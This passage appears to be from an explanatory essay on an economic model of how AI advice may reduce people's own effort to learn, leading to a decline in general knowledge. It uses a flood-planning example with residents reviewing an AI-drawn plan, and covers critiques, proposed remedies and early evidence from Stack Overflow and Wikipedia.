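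Acemoglu and colleagues predict a loss of general knowledge, while the knowledge that reviewers need is mostly local. Their first equation still has a worrying implication for reviewers. Suppose that, without AI, b is 1 and a resident's own effort adds 3. With AI advice worth 3, her effort might add only 1.5. She is better informed than before, because her total has risen from 4 to 5.5. But if the same AI draws up the flood plan, it already has the knowledge it gave her, and what she can add from her own effort has fallen by half. She may also be more confident in her review, because the plan agrees with all the advice she got from the AI.

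The model leaves out several things that would protect local knowledge. It draws each person's circumstances again each period, so nothing anyone learns about a street lasts, whereas the gate has been there for years. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model also has no overlapping generations, so no older people can pass on what they know. A resident can also benefit from knowing that a gate is locked without having any theory of floods.

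*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises the model for assuming that AI produces no general knowledge. It also points out that nobody has measured how sharply people cut their effort when AI advice improves, which determines whether knowledge collapses. In the model, the disutility of effort e is eᵃ/a, and people can get stuck in the state with no general knowledge only if a is below 1.25, which means that effort responds very strongly to its rewards. In an extension of the model, Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI that generates new knowledge. General knowledge then no longer falls to zero, but it can still decline.

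The proposed remedies differ too. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT research centre that published the model, describes a temporary ban on such AI until general knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent limit on its accuracy. A deliberately less accurate flood warning, for example, would be hard to defend to people whose homes were about to flood. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls such restrictions politically infeasible and prefers better ways of pooling what people have learned, which the model also supports.

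The evidence so far concerns shared knowledge. People ask and answer fewer questions on the programming site Stack Overflow now that they can ask AI, and they read and write less on Wikipedia about subjects that ChatGPT covers well. It is not yet known whether people also know less about their own streets. Residents learned about the mill gate by finding it locked on their way home, and AI advice would prevent that only by changing where they walk. A phone that always sent them round by the road would do this, and after a few years residents might remember the bridge as open, and the planner's map might show it as open too.
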